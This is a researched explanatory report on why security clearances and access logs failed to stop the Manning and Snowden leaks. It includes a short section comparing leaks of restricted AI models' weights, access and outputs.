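# Insider leaks despite background checks and access logs

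## How clearances and access logs are meant to prevent leaks

An insider leak is a disclosure of secrets by someone who had permission to handle them. The United States government tries to prevent such leaks mainly by checking people's backgrounds before granting access and keeping computer records of what they do afterwards. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, sent hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to the website WikiLeaks in 2010. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large store of files on electronic surveillance in 2013. Jack Teixeira of the Massachusetts Air National Guard posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023. All three were cleared insiders, meaning people with authorised access to secrets who had passed a government background check, and some record of their computer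 use existed, but neither safeguard stopped them. The FBI's *Criminal Complaint* (2023) charged Teixeira with keeping and passing on national defence information. In the supporting affidavit, which the national security blog emptywheel quotes in *The Investigation into Jack Teixeira*, an FBI agent cited logs showing that he opened one document about a day before another user reposted its contents.

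### From questionnaire to clearance

A clearance is an official decision to trust a person with secrets up to a given level. The levels are based on how much harm a disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Some material, such as intelligence sources and methods, is kept in compartments with stricter access rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), about 4.2 million people held a clearance in October 2019, nearly 1.4 million of them at Top Secret.

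An agency that needs a person for a particular job must sponsor them before they can apply for a clearance. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions*, it covers homes, schools, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, criminal records, illegal drugs, unpaid debts, alcohol, mental health counselling and earlier clearances.

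*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research institute RAND, describes how agencies vet applicants. The agency first runs quick checks of credit, citizenship and law enforcement databases. Some agencies then issue an interim clearance, which lets applicants start reading secrets before their full investigation is finished. In that investigation, an investigator compares the applicant's questionnaire with official records, talks to references and, where the post requires it, interviews the applicant about gaps and contradictions.

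The depth of a background investigation depends on the clearance level. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95% of federal background investigations. According to the Congressional Research Service, DCSA charged $420 in 2023 for the type that normally precedes a Secret clearance and $5,410 for the type that precedes Top Secret. The cheaper type consists mostly of record searches.

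The investigator gathers the facts, and an adjudicator, a trained official, weighs them and grants or refuses the clearance. Adjudicators across the government apply the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive from the Director of National Intelligence that contains 13 guidelines. Three deal with loyalty: allegiance to the United States, ties that foreigners could use to influence the applicant, and signs of preferring another country. Seven deal with character and private life: sexual behaviour, honesty and general conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, mental health and crime. The last three cover the applicant's record with protected information, their use of computer systems, and outside jobs or activities that could conflict with the post.

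Each heading in the directive lists conduct that raises a concern and circumstances that mitigate it. Unpaid debt, for instance, counts against an applicant, but less so if it followed a job loss and the applicant is paying it back. The adjudicator has to judge the "whole person": how serious and recent the conduct was, the applicant's age at the time, the motive, whether anyone could use the conduct to apply pressure, and how likely it is to happen again. Very little disqualifies an applicant automatically, although current use of illegal drugs generally rules a person out. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) tells applicants that no country blacklist exists and that neither a bankruptcy nor an arrest is disqualifying in itself.

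The directive requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, but also to give weight to a long list of mitigating conditions. An official who took the first instruction literally would clear hardly anyone with a complicated past. The decision is usually a plain yes or no. An adjudicator can grant a clearance with conditions, such as extra monitoring or limits on access, but the directive treats this as an exception that needs its own entry in the records. A person who barely satisfied the adjudicator therefore usually gets the same clearance as one who raised no concern.

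Clearance holders used to be reinvestigated every five to ten years. DCSA ended these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Continuous vetting has replaced them, using automated checks of records such as arrests, credit and foreign travel. People must still update their questionnaire every five years, a rule that DCSA (2026) extended in May to cleared contractors at every level.

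### What the process looks for

Most of the guidelines address one of two risks. Those on relatives abroad, debts and secret habits are about whether a foreign service could bribe, blackmail or persuade the applicant. Interest in drugs, drinking, crime and earlier misuse of computers comes from the concern that the applicant does not follow rules. Dishonesty is relevant to both risks, and it also undermines the background check, because investigators start from what applicants disclose. The Security Executive Agent therefore normally treats refusing to cooperate or answer truthfully as grounds for denial, and Walsh and colleagues warn that hiding drug use can do more damage than the drug use itself.

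Loyalty is harder to check. According to the directive, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." An applicant therefore passes by showing no signs of disloyalty, which is weaker evidence than positive signs of loyalty would be.

The directive does ask adjudicators to look ahead in one respect, when they estimate whether past misconduct will continue or recur. They can make that estimate only if there is past misconduct, such as an earlier leak. The guideline on handling protected information is also of little use when the applicant has never held any. The armed forces clear many young applicants, who have short histories to investigate.

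A cleared person's reasons for leaking may arise after the clearance decision. They may read a file that appals them, quarrel with a superior or want to impress friends. Teixeira's motive was of the last kind, according to members of his chat group. PBS's *Billing records from Discord server helped FBI identify suspect in military docs* reports their account that he began posting images of documents because he was annoyed that others were not taking him seriously. No guideline covers how an applicant would react to an unimpressed online audience or to finding a secret programme that they believed to be illegal, and a questionnaire probably could not get useful answers about either.

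### Need to know on a shared network

A clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets. To open a particular document, they are also supposed to need it for their own duties, a rule known as need to know. This rule should limit the damage when the decision to clear someone turns out to be wrong. If one in a million cleared people decided to leak in a given year, that would be about four people out of 4.2 million, and the harm would depend largely on how much each of them could access.

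When files were kept on paper, a person enforced the need-to-know rule. Whoever kept the safe could ask why a visitor wanted a file, and would notice someone photocopying for six hours. On a network, the rule applies only to the extent that someone has set permissions for each folder and user. This is tedious and requires guessing in advance who will need what.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, there was also a strong argument against enforcing need to know too strictly. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, found that agencies had failed to pool what they knew, and it urged them to move from a culture of need to know towards one of sharing. Agencies put more material on common networks such as SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information up to Secret, where analysts could often open reports from well outside their own field. This was useful because nobody can know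 beforehand which report from which office will matter. But in many places it meant that people were expected to follow need to know, with nothing to stop them if they didn't. The Security Executive Agent's adjudicative guidelines list viewing or downloading material on a secure system beyond one's need to know as conduct that raises a concern, which implies that such systems don't always block it.

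Some accounts are difficult to restrict even in principle. A privileged user, such as a systems administrator, has an account that can access or change what ordinary accounts cannot, because the job is to move files, repair permissions and keep the machines running.

### Recording, reviewing, alerting and blocking

Officials often describe a network as "audited", and the word can cover four quite different functions.

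Recording means that the system stores an access log, or audit trail, of who opened, copied or printed what, and when. Reviewing means that someone later reads the log, or runs software over it, to look for things that should not be there. Alerting means that software notifies a person when activity meets set conditions. User activity monitoring software both records what people do on their computers and raises such alerts. Blocking means that the system prevents an action, for example by disabling the ports that accept memory sticks or by requiring a second authorised person to take part, which is known as two-person control.

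Of blocking, alerts and monthly reviews, only blocking stops an action by itself. An alert helps if somebody reads it and acts before the material has left the building. A monthly review does little to stop a theft that takes an afternoon.

An access log can help identify a leaker without preventing the leak, as a hypothetical case shows. An analyst works at an agency whose 5,000 employees share one network. For four weeks, she prints three reports each working day about a region she does not cover and carries them home in her bag, 60 in all. The log records her name, the file, the printer, and the time of each print job, along with about two million other events a day. Nobody reads the log, and the agency's only alert fires when someone prints more than 200 pages in a day, which she never comes close to doing. In the fifth week, a newspaper publishes two of the reports. Investigators search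 the log and find that four people printed the first report, and that she is the only one of them who also printed the second.

A better alert, triggered by printing reports about regions outside her assignment, might have caught her in the first week if someone had taken it seriously. Blocking those print jobs would have kept the first report in the building, at least until she thought of photographing the screen. But it would also have blocked colleagues who had good reasons to read about other regions, so agencies are reluctant to block very much.

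Logging access can still prevent some leaks indirectly, because people who expect investigators to trace them may decide not to leak. This probably deters people who are merely curious quite well, but it is much less effective against someone who has accepted that they will be caught or is not thinking about it.

### Prevented, detected or identified

A control can prevent a leak, detect it in progress early enough for someone to cut it short, or identify the leaker afterwards, and it helps to assess these separately. The detection lag is the time from the first known removal or disclosure to the leaker's identification, and it can run from days to decades.

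Identifying a leaker ends that person's access and may discourage others, but it cannot undo the leak. People easily confuse identifying leakers with preventing leaks, because an arrest within days of the first headlines is highly visible and looks like good security.

Access logs may help less than they first appear to, even in identifying a leaker. In Teixeira's case, PBS reported that billing records from Discord, a private company, helped the FBI find him. The FBI also alleged that he searched a classified system for the word "leak" on 6 April 2023, the day *The New York Times* first wrote about the breach. The documents were already public by then. Emptywheel quotes the FBI agent as saying that an agency "can monitor certain searches", which leaves unclear whether the search triggered an alert at the time or somebody found it later.

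### What can leak from a restricted AI model

AI developers now face a similar problem. A restricted model is an AI model that its developer offers only to approved people or organisations because of what it can do, such as finding ways to break into software. Approval resembles a clearance, and the developer can log every request. But "leak" can mean the loss of three different things, and approval and logging affect each differently.

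The first is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model without the developer's safeguards or logs, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Customers who use the model over the internet never hold the weights, so the insiders who matter most here are staff at the developer and at the companies that host the model.

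Access to the model can leak without the weights leaking. For example, an approved user might lend a colleague a password, or set up a service that forwards strangers' requests under the user's own name. Once the developer notices, it can stop this by closing the account. It has a fair chance of noticing because every request still runs through machines that it or its host controls.

Outputs are what the model produces, such as working attack code or a list of flaws in a widely used program. An approved user can obtain them for a legitimate purpose and then send them to anybody. Of the three, outputs are the closest to what Manning, Snowden and Teixeira took. They are small, ordinary files that are easy to copy, and the developer's log doesn't record what happens to one after the user saves it elsewhere.

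## The Manning leaks of 2010

Chelsea Manning, named in records of the time as Bradley Manning, joined the United States Army in 2007 and trained as an intelligence analyst. The Army gave her a clearance for that work and a higher one before she deployed. According to the Army appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Manning*, available on FindLaw, she signed two non-disclosure agreements in 2008. In June of that year she also made a slide show warning against putting secrets on the internet. In October 2009 she arrived at Forward Operating Base Hammer, near Baghdad, where she worked in a secure room with access to SIPRNet.

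Manning took the material out in batches, starting with a large store of incident reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. She copied them to a CD at work, carried it to her quarters, moved the files to her own laptop and then to a memory card, and uploaded them to WikiLeaks while on leave in Maryland in January 2010. Back in Iraq, she sent a cable from the American embassy in Reykjavik, a video of a helicopter attack and 700 assessments of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. From late March she copied about 250,000 State Department cables. A military judge convicted her in July 2013 and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017.

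Manning's reasons for leaking seem to have formed after the Army gave her a security clearance. In her appeal, *Manning Filed Brief*, her lawyers wrote that she believed the public had a right to know the toll of the two wars. She had learned much of what she knew about that toll from files her job required her to read.

### What her supervisors saw

Lieutenant General Robert Caslen led the Army's investigation. The journalist O'Brien (2012), in *Investigations*, pieced its findings together from court filings and press interviews with unnamed officials, so the details are second-hand. Caslen's team reportedly did not fault the decision to clear Manning, but found that her direct supervisor at Fort Drum, New York, had reported her throwing chairs and shouting at higher-ranking soldiers. The supervisor and a mental health specialist both advised against sending her to Iraq. Her commanders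 sent her anyway because the unit was short of analysts and they hoped to deal with her discipline there, but once in Iraq, each of them assumed that somebody else was handling it.

The Washington Times (2013) used court-martial records to list further incidents during the deployment. In December 2009 Manning tipped a table of computers onto the floor while another soldier was counselling her about lateness. On 26 April 2010 Paul Adkins, the senior sergeant in her section, wrote a memo about her blank stares and unfinished sentences, but he addressed it to the record, not to a superior. In May a supervisor found her curled up in a fetal position, and later that day she punched a colleague in the face. Nobody moved to revoke her clearance until her arrest. Adkins testified that the section needed her as an analyst. The Army demoted him and took action against 15 people in all.

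The Army did have a channel for reporting such behaviour. It had appointed another of her supervisors, Kyle Balonek, as security representative for the secure room, and his duties included starting reports that could lead to a soldier losing their clearance. According to a defence filing that O'Brien quotes, he would testify that he never carried out those duties.

Outbursts and distress are poor evidence that someone is about to leak, because plenty of soldiers in a war zone are angry or unwell. Some of what the records list as odd behaviour was only Manning's sexuality and her struggle over her gender, at a time when the Army barred openly gay soldiers. Her violence alone gave her commander good grounds to withdraw her access, and doing so would have prevented the leak, though he had no particular reason to expect one.

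If the Army had kept her at Fort Drum, she could not have leaked from Iraq. Removing her access in December would have protected the cables and the detainee files, and perhaps the war reports, depending on when she copied them. By the time Adkins wrote his memo, WikiLeaks had already published the helicopter video.

### Why an analyst in Iraq could read cables from Iceland

The cables were stored in a State Department database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. According to Courthouse News, it grew out of a programme that the Defense Department began after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to share more of diplomats' information with soldiers. The Defense Department paid for the work, and the State Department put the cables on SIPRNet.

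Charlie Wisecarver, the State Department's former chief technology officer, explained the access rules at the trial. *Content, access, and value of the State Department cables* (Fuller, 2013), a courtroom report for Manning's support network, records his testimony that anyone who could get onto SIPRNet could open the database by default, and that no mechanism stopped users from downloading from it. HuffPost reported from the same hearing that the department had set up no authorisation or authentication of its own and relied on the military's background checks and security measures.

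That meant relying on the vetting of a great many people. HuffPost reported that the network had 2.5 million users. *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), the Defense Department's written evidence to the Senate, gave a much lower official figure of 400,000 to 500,000 users within that department. Even the lower number was too large for State to know who was reading.

The State Department withheld Top Secret material and cables with the more restrictive distribution labels from the database. It limited access even more strictly among its own staff. Patrick Kennedy, its under secretary for management, told senators that officials on the French and Japan desks receive different sets of cables.

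At a March 2011 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Senator Susan Collins asked Patrick Kennedy of the State Department why a private in Iraq could read cables about countries that had nothing to do with her work. Kennedy replied that State could not sensibly decide, across 65 agencies, which soldier should see which cable, so each receiving agency took on the job of controlling access by its own people. Thomas Ferguson, a senior Defense Department intelligence official, testified that the owner of each SIPRNet site decides who may enter it. The committee published the hearing transcript as *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012).

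Each answer is reasonable separately, but together they left a gap. State expected Defense to limit the readers, Defense expected the owners of information to do it, and nobody checked whether a given user needed a given cable. Frontline's *Witnesses Testify About WikiLeaks Suspect's Computer Skills* (2013) reports Balonek's testimony that nothing prohibited analysts in Manning's unit from browsing SIPRNet in idle hours. The background check established that Manning was eligible to see secrets, and it therefore also took the place of any decision about which ones.

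### Logs without readers

The State Department's firewall recorded connections between Manning's computers and the cable database. David Shaver, an Army forensic examiner, testified that it logged about 149,000 transmissions in a single day. That averages more than one per second, although the total may include failed attempts. The judge asked whether a person could do this without software, and Shaver said they would be "clicking a lot", according to Courthouse News.

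Nobody seems to have noticed the downloading at the time. FCW's *WikiLeaks source exploited security flaw* (2010) reported that the database could not detect unauthorised downloads. The State Department inspector general's *AUD-IT-12-44-04* later recommended that the department add audit trails to the database to log what users and administrators did, which implies that it lacked them. The records that did exist had significant gaps, probably because one of the logging systems had failed.

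Logging was worse at the base. Captain Thomas Cherepko, who ran the brigade's network, testified that his team kept only general server logs for troubleshooting. He could give investigators some of the records they asked for, but others had never existed. O'Brien describes Cherepko's testimony in detail in *Witness*.

Senator Collins found this baffling. She said her credit card company could spot a strange purchase almost at once, and a 2007 law she had helped write already required audit features on such systems. Ferguson answered that the Defense Department had begun installing monitoring software in 2008. At the time of the leaks, it was running on about 40% of systems in the continental United States and on none in the war zone. The war zone had many different kinds of machines, each needing separate work, and officials were mostly worried about outsiders breaking in.

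The credit card comparison fits some of the leaks better than others. An alert for bulk downloading should have caught the cables, since an automated program was pulling them from another department's database faster than anyone could read them. The war reports would have been harder to catch, because Manning's job included downloading incident reports and plotting them on maps, so a large download would have looked like ordinary work. WikiLeaks already had the war reports by the time the cable downloads began.

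Reform was slow. A 2012 audit found that State Department staff still did not periodically review the logs of any application the auditors examined, according to extracts in CRE's *State Dept. OIG*. A 2011 presidential order had required agencies to set up insider-threat programmes, but the Army formally established its own only on 31 July 2013, the day after the verdict in Manning's trial, according to *Army Establishes Insider Threat Program* (Aftergood, 2013).

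### Blank discs and trust

The secure room had one working physical control. Shaver testified at a pretrial hearing, documented in O'Brien's *Transcript*, that the USB ports on both of Manning's classified computers were dead. The CD burners still worked, for practical reasons. The brigade gave information to Iraqi forces on disc, and analysts kept backup copies because one of the main computers tended to crash in the heat and dust.

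Discs were everywhere, and many had no label. Soldiers also brought in films, music and games and stored them on the classified shared drive. Cherepko deleted these files, but they kept reappearing. He told his superiors, who did nothing as far as he knew. Manning later described bringing in a rewritable disc labelled as a Lady Gaga album, erasing the music and copying files onto it. She said she hardly needed the disguise because everyone around her was burning discs too.

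The rules forbade soldiers to take classified material out, and soldiers had to sign an acceptable use policy. But Cherepko told the hearing that only trust stopped them from taking it. The brigade kept the signed policies on paper for more than 2,000 users. When investigators asked for Manning's copy, Cherepko could not find hers or his own.

Caslen admonished Cherepko in March 2011 for not getting the network accredited, a process in which the Defense Department checks a system against its minimum security standards. Cherepko had never filed the necessary documents in his career and did not know how, according to the Mail & Guardian's *'WikiLeaker' hearing told of Iraq base's security lapses* (2011). The paperwork probably would not have stopped Manning. An assessor might well have listed the CD burners as a weakness, but the brigade could still have kept them because it needed them.

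### A tip from an online contact

On 20 May 2010 Manning began chatting online with Adrian Lamo, a computer hacker, and told him what she had done. Lamo reported her on 25 May, and the Army confined her about five days later. In the four months or so since her first upload, WikiLeaks had published the Reykjavik cable, the helicopter video and an Army counterintelligence report about WikiLeaks itself, so officials had public evidence that somebody with access was leaking. Accounts of the case credit Lamo's tip with identifying her, and none mentions an earlier alert or log review.

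The logs became useful once investigators had Manning's name. They showed that her accounts had searched an intelligence website for "WikiLeaks" more than 20 times and for "Iceland" about 25 times. They also showed that Wget, a free program that downloads files in bulk, had appeared on her computers. Shaver recovered more than 100,000 deleted cables from a classified machine that she shared with another analyst. He could not tie the file containing them to any user's profile, and he agreed with the defence that he could not rule out shared passwords.

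Manning's personal laptop held her conversations with Lamo and with a contact saved under the name of Julian Assange, the head of WikiLeaks. Investigators also found classified files on a memory card at her aunt's house in Maryland. They would have had no obvious reason to examine the laptop or the card if Lamo had not reported her.

### Whether she got past any barrier

Manning pleaded guilty to sending out cables, but she disputed the charge that she had obtained them by exceeding her authorised access, an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors argued that she exceeded her access by using Wget, which the Army had not approved for its classified network. The defence pointed out that she was allowed to read every cable she took. The *Defense Reply to Government Response to Renewed Defense Motion to Dismiss* (2012) called the Wget theory "simply a red herring".

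Gerald Mundy, the State Department manager who examined the firewall logs, found no sign that Manning had used tools to defeat the firewall, a point in the defence's favour. But prosecutors said she had asked WikiLeaks for help cracking a password so that she could browse the network anonymously.

The judge convicted Manning on the charge, and the appeals court upheld the conviction in 2018. Wget had contacted the server directly, bypassing the State Department's web portal, where users had to click through to each cable. The court added that clicking through the portal 75 times, once for each cable in the charge, would have raised a different issue. It also rejected the argument that an access restriction has to be technical. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers objected, in NACDL's *United States v. Manning* (2018), that the courts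 had misunderstood the technology and that breaking a written rule about computer use is not a break-in.

The two sides disagreed about the law, but their accounts of the cables are close in practical terms. The portal made copying tedious but did not check whether Manning should have a cable. Her breach was installing unapproved software, which she had promised not to do.

### The case for sharing so widely

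Ferguson acknowledged to the senators that this was a deliberate choice. "We took a risk," he said. Many agencies in the United States had closed the ports on their computers a decade or more earlier, but commanders in the war zone wanted troops to search any database on SIPRNet and carry the results quickly to other networks, including those of allied forces. Officials accepted the danger of doing without other controls partly because, in Ferguson's words, "these people are cleared".

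The senators sympathized with the policy of sharing intelligence, but not with how the departments had carried it out. In late 2009, while Manning was in Iraq, an Army major shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in Texas and a man tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day. Collins said that in both cases officials had credible warnings and failed to pass them on. Senator Joseph Lieberman said shared intelligence had let forces in Iraq and Afghanistan act on the results of one raid within an hour. The Markle Task Force, an outside group on national security and information, told the committee that the leak did not justify sharing less information.

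These are good arguments for letting an analyst in Iraq see a lot about Iraq, but they are weaker for cables about Iceland. Takai and Ferguson doubted that anyone could limit access so neatly. They wrote that access controls could keep a financial analyst out of most intelligence files, but that a general intelligence analyst would still need enormous amounts of data.

Sharing files widely mostly requires letting people read them, not letting them take copies away. After the leaks, the Defense Department disabled disc-writing on about 88% of its SIPRNet machines. It allowed disc-writing on the rest only under strict controls, such as designated kiosks with two-person control. Ferguson testified that troops could still move at the same speed. He had a strong incentive to say so, but if he was right, unrestricted disc-writing had provided little benefit.

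The State Department responded more strictly, cutting off SIPRNet's access to its cable database in November 2010. It kept sending cables to the same agencies by other routes, which had carried about 2.4 million cables while the database took in 250,000. *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (Kennedy, 2011) also described a compromise under study that would let cleared staff at other agencies search subject lines, then ask their own agency for the full text.

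### Would another control have stopped her?

The block on disc-writing is the safeguard most likely to have stopped Manning, who carried batches of files out of the room on CDs. But the 12% of machines that kept their disc burners were largely in deployed areas, so a base like Hammer might well have kept some. The safeguard there would have been the second person at the kiosk. In a room where soldiers watched films from the classified drive and nobody was punished for it, that person might have approved anything a respected analyst asked for.

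Manning might also have found another way to get the data out. Her supervisors thought her unusually good with computers, and she had at least looked into hiding her tracks. But she told Lamo that the culture of the place "fed opportunities", and someone who leaks because it is easy may give up when it becomes difficult. The trial did not have to determine whether she would have kept trying.

The lawyers and witnesses also had their own interests. The defence wanted the base to look lawless, prosecutors wanted the rules to look clear, and several of the soldiers who testified had careers to protect. Balonek testified at the trial only under immunity. The court also never learned whether other analysts had copied as much as Manning without passing it on, because Shaver had not made a full forensic examination of the other computers in the secure room and could not say whether Wget was on them.

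## The Snowden leaks of 2012 to 2013

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, was also collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Its source was Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old contractor at the agency's site in Hawaii. He had first received a Top Secret clearance in 2005 and had spent most of the years since as a systems administrator, a privileged user whose work included moving other people's files between servers.

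Snowden flew to Moscow on 23 June and has never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence about him as one did in Manning's case. The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), which the government declassified with heavy redactions. Members of the committee called him a traitor, and he and several journalists dispute much of what the review says about his character. Its account of his vetting and monitoring is probably more reliable, since most of it embarrasses the agencies that supplied the information.

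### One adverse comment

A language research centre at the University of Maryland sponsored Snowden for his first clearance. By then he had dropped out of high school and left the Army Reserve after five months. The only thing investigators found against him was that a woman, whose relationship to him the government has blacked out, did not recommend him for access to secrets. But a counsellor he had seen recommended him without reservations, and he passed a polygraph test. He worked at the centre's reception desk for four months.

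An official who refused Snowden a clearance on that evidence would have struggled to defend the decision. He kept the clearance after he left the desk job. By August 2006 he had moved, through a contractor, to the CIA, which trained him to run its communications equipment abroad and sent him to Geneva in 2007.

Snowden's record at the CIA was much worse. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he complained to the agency's inspector general about his supervisor within three months of joining. In Geneva, another supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour in about half a year. In September 2008 he asked to leave the post early. The CIA refused, but he flew back to Washington anyway for medical appointments. His supervisors recommended that he not return.

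One incident from this period shows how hard such records are to interpret. The CIA called Snowden in for talks with a senior officer after he changed how his performance review appeared on screen. In an explanation quoted in Techdirt's *Snowden's Negative Writeup By The CIA Was For Whistleblowing* (2013), he said he had found a security flaw in the software, and his supervisor had let him prove it by adding harmless code to his own review. A more senior manager, with whom he had clashed before, then put a critical comment in his file. Anyone who later read only that comment could not have known whether he had tampered with a personnel system or reported a flaw in it.

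### A warning that arrived after the check

Perot Systems, an NSA contractor, sponsored Snowden for a job on 25 March 2009, while he was still on the CIA's payroll. On 31 March the NSA's security staff looked him up in Scattered Castles, the database intelligence agencies use to share clearance records. They saw nothing against him and approved his access on 7 April.

The CIA then entered a warning in the database. The government has blacked out the warning's wording and date, but the House Intelligence Committee wrote that the NSA had made its check three weeks earlier. That would put the warning at about 21 April, two weeks after the approval. The database should have alerted the NSA to the new entry but did not, a fault that officials later fixed. The NSA's check was accurate on the day, but repeating it in May would probably have turned up the warning.

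Nobody outside the government knows how serious the warning was. In October 2013 Eric Schmitt of *The New York Times* reported that Snowden's supervisor in Geneva had written a negative report about a change in his behaviour and work habits. Two officials told Schmitt that the CIA had also suspected Snowden of trying to break into files he wasn't authorised to see. The CIA denied this the next day in a statement quoted in Techdirt's *CIA Warned About Snowden Trying To Get Into Computers He Wasn't Authorized* (2013). The committee was unsure whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had seen the warning.

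A senior official told Schmitt that the clearance databases tracked major breaches of rules, not milder complaints about conduct. If so, either the CIA must have considered this entry a major breach, or somebody used the database more freely than the official believed. In September 2010, Dell, which had bought Perot Systems, tried to move Snowden to a job supporting the CIA's computers, and the CIA refused him access because of the entry. Dell put him on leave for three months and then found him a post on a CIA contract that needed no clearance.

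The warning therefore worked as intended once an agency looked for it, but by then Snowden had spent more than a year at NSA sites. In 2012 he returned to NSA work in Hawaii. The committee did not explain in the declassified text why the warning failed to stop him the second time.

### The reinvestigation of 2011

Snowden was due for a periodic reinvestigation in the autumn of 2010. U.S. Investigations Services (USIS), the largest private supplier of federal background checks, finished it in May 2011 and reported nothing adverse, although the CIA had turned him away eight months earlier.

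After the leaks, the National Counterintelligence Executive, the official then in charge of efforts against foreign spies, had the file reviewed and called it "incomplete". The investigators had not tried to confirm that Snowden had worked for the CIA or to speak to his supervisors there. They had taken his word about a past security violation. Only his mother and his girlfriend, whom he had named as references, had vouched for his character.

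Snowden's supervisors in Geneva could have told the investigators about the counselling sessions and his trip home against orders. The adjudicator could then have weighed these incidents, and would probably have had a reason to ask the CIA what its warning meant. Snowden might still have kept his clearance, because many people fall out with a boss.

Snowden took another polygraph in early 2012, before his move to Hawaii. The first attempt was inconclusive. According to the House Intelligence Committee, NSA security staff learned nothing more from it, and he passed on the second attempt. The inconclusive result gave the agency little evidence either way, but the agency could have called the CIA, his former employer.

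### The company that skipped its reviews

USIS's contract required a trained reviewer to check every investigation before delivery. The Justice Department alleged that from March 2008 to September 2012 the company deliberately skipped many of these reviews to increase its revenue, a practice its staff called "dumping" or "flushing". House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014) quotes the government's figure of at least 665,000 investigations, about 40% of the company's total in that period. USIS received 90% of its fee when it delivered a file, so skipping a review brought payment sooner.

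The Office of Personnel Management, which bought the checks, came close to discovering the dumping in April 2011, when it noticed that four USIS employees had released 13,113 reports in a week. In a 40-hour week, each of them would have approved a report about every 44 seconds. USIS blamed a gap in the agency's systems, and the dumping allegedly continued for another 17 months. According to the government's complaint, USIS staff also worked out which types of case the agency was likely to audit and avoided dumping those.

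The case began with Blake Percival, a USIS manager who said the company fired him in June 2011 for refusing to dump files. He sued under a law that lets private individuals bring fraud claims on the government's behalf. The government joined his suit in October 2013, according to the Justice Department's *US Government Intervenes in False Claims Lawsuit Against United States Investigations Services*. USIS and its parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2015, then settled without any court finding USIS liable. In the settlement, they gave up at least $30 million that they said the government owed them.

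The suit does not explain Snowden's clearance. Raymond, in *Firm That Vetted Snowden In $30 Million Settlement With U.S.*, reported for Reuters that the suit was separate from questions about the firm's work on him, and nobody has shown publicly that his file was among those dumped. The investigators were responsible for the missing interviews, but a reviewer who read the file should have noticed that it covered a former CIA employee and included no interviews with anyone from the CIA.

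### Copying that looked like work

Snowden moved to Hawaii at the end of March 2012. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he began downloading files in bulk from the NSA's networks on 12 July. One of his tools was Wget, which Manning had installed without permission in Iraq. At the NSA it was available to administrators, who needed it to copy large numbers of files over slow connections. Snowden gave it lists of internal web pages, and it downloaded whatever was on them. The committee wrote that none of his methods required advanced computer skills.

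Snowden could easily reach much of the material. Officials interviewed in NPR's *Officials* (2013) said the documents he leaked were in a shared area of the NSA's internal website, open to anyone with the right clearance. The agency had put them there so that its analysts could read and discuss each other's work, a practice it adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Snowden's duties included finding the especially sensitive documents in this area and moving them somewhere more secure.

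Unlike Manning's brigade in Iraq, the NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic. Snowden's copying did not set them off because an administrator in his post was expected to transfer large volumes of data.

Changing the alert threshold is a difficult way to solve this problem. If an analyst who normally opens 40 documents a day opens 4,000, the change is obvious, but an administrator replacing a server may have to copy 100,000 files overnight. A threshold low enough to detect theft would trigger an alert at every such job, and people would soon ignore the alerts, while one high enough to avoid these false alarms could miss a large theft. Software could instead check whether the files were related to the administrator's current task, but then somebody would have to keep an accurate list of every administrator's tasks.

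In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive held far more data than most employees' and asked him about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and the colleague accepted it. The Durango Herald's *Snowden used low-cost tool to best NSA*, a reprint from *The New York Times*, adds that agency officials briefly challenged him and that he kept copying afterwards. Scripps News reported that he was challenged more than once and said he was doing routine maintenance. He often did such maintenance, so his questioners could not easily disprove this.

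The Hawaii site also lacked the newest monitoring software, which the White House had ordered intelligence agencies to install after the Manning leaks. According to Reuters' *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013), Hawaii lacked the network capacity to run it properly. An intelligence official suggested that any other NSA site would probably have caught Snowden. That may be right, because the new software was meant to detect unusual behaviour by individual users as well as unusual traffic. But officials had an interest in presenting Hawaii as an exception, and if a better alert had led someone to question Snowden, he would still have said he was backing up files.

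### Borrowed passwords

Snowden used his administrator privileges to search his colleagues' personal network drives and copy what interested him. When he wanted material he could not open with his own account, he asked several colleagues for their login details. The NSA later revoked the clearance of one colleague who had agreed, and that colleague resigned. WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data* (2013) cites a Reuters report that as many as 25 people may have given him their login details after he said he needed them for his job.

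Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Reuters that people in the classified world presume that colleagues with security clearances are trustworthy. An office could hardly function without some of that trust, but it meant that Snowden's clearance helped him get past the limits on his account. It also made the access logs less reliable as evidence, because anything he opened with a borrowed login would appear under someone else's name.

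Snowden knew how the NSA recorded activity on its workstations, and one type of machine, common in Hawaii during a change of equipment, also left a gap in the logs that he could use. The House Intelligence Committee found no evidence that the NSA knew about the gap.

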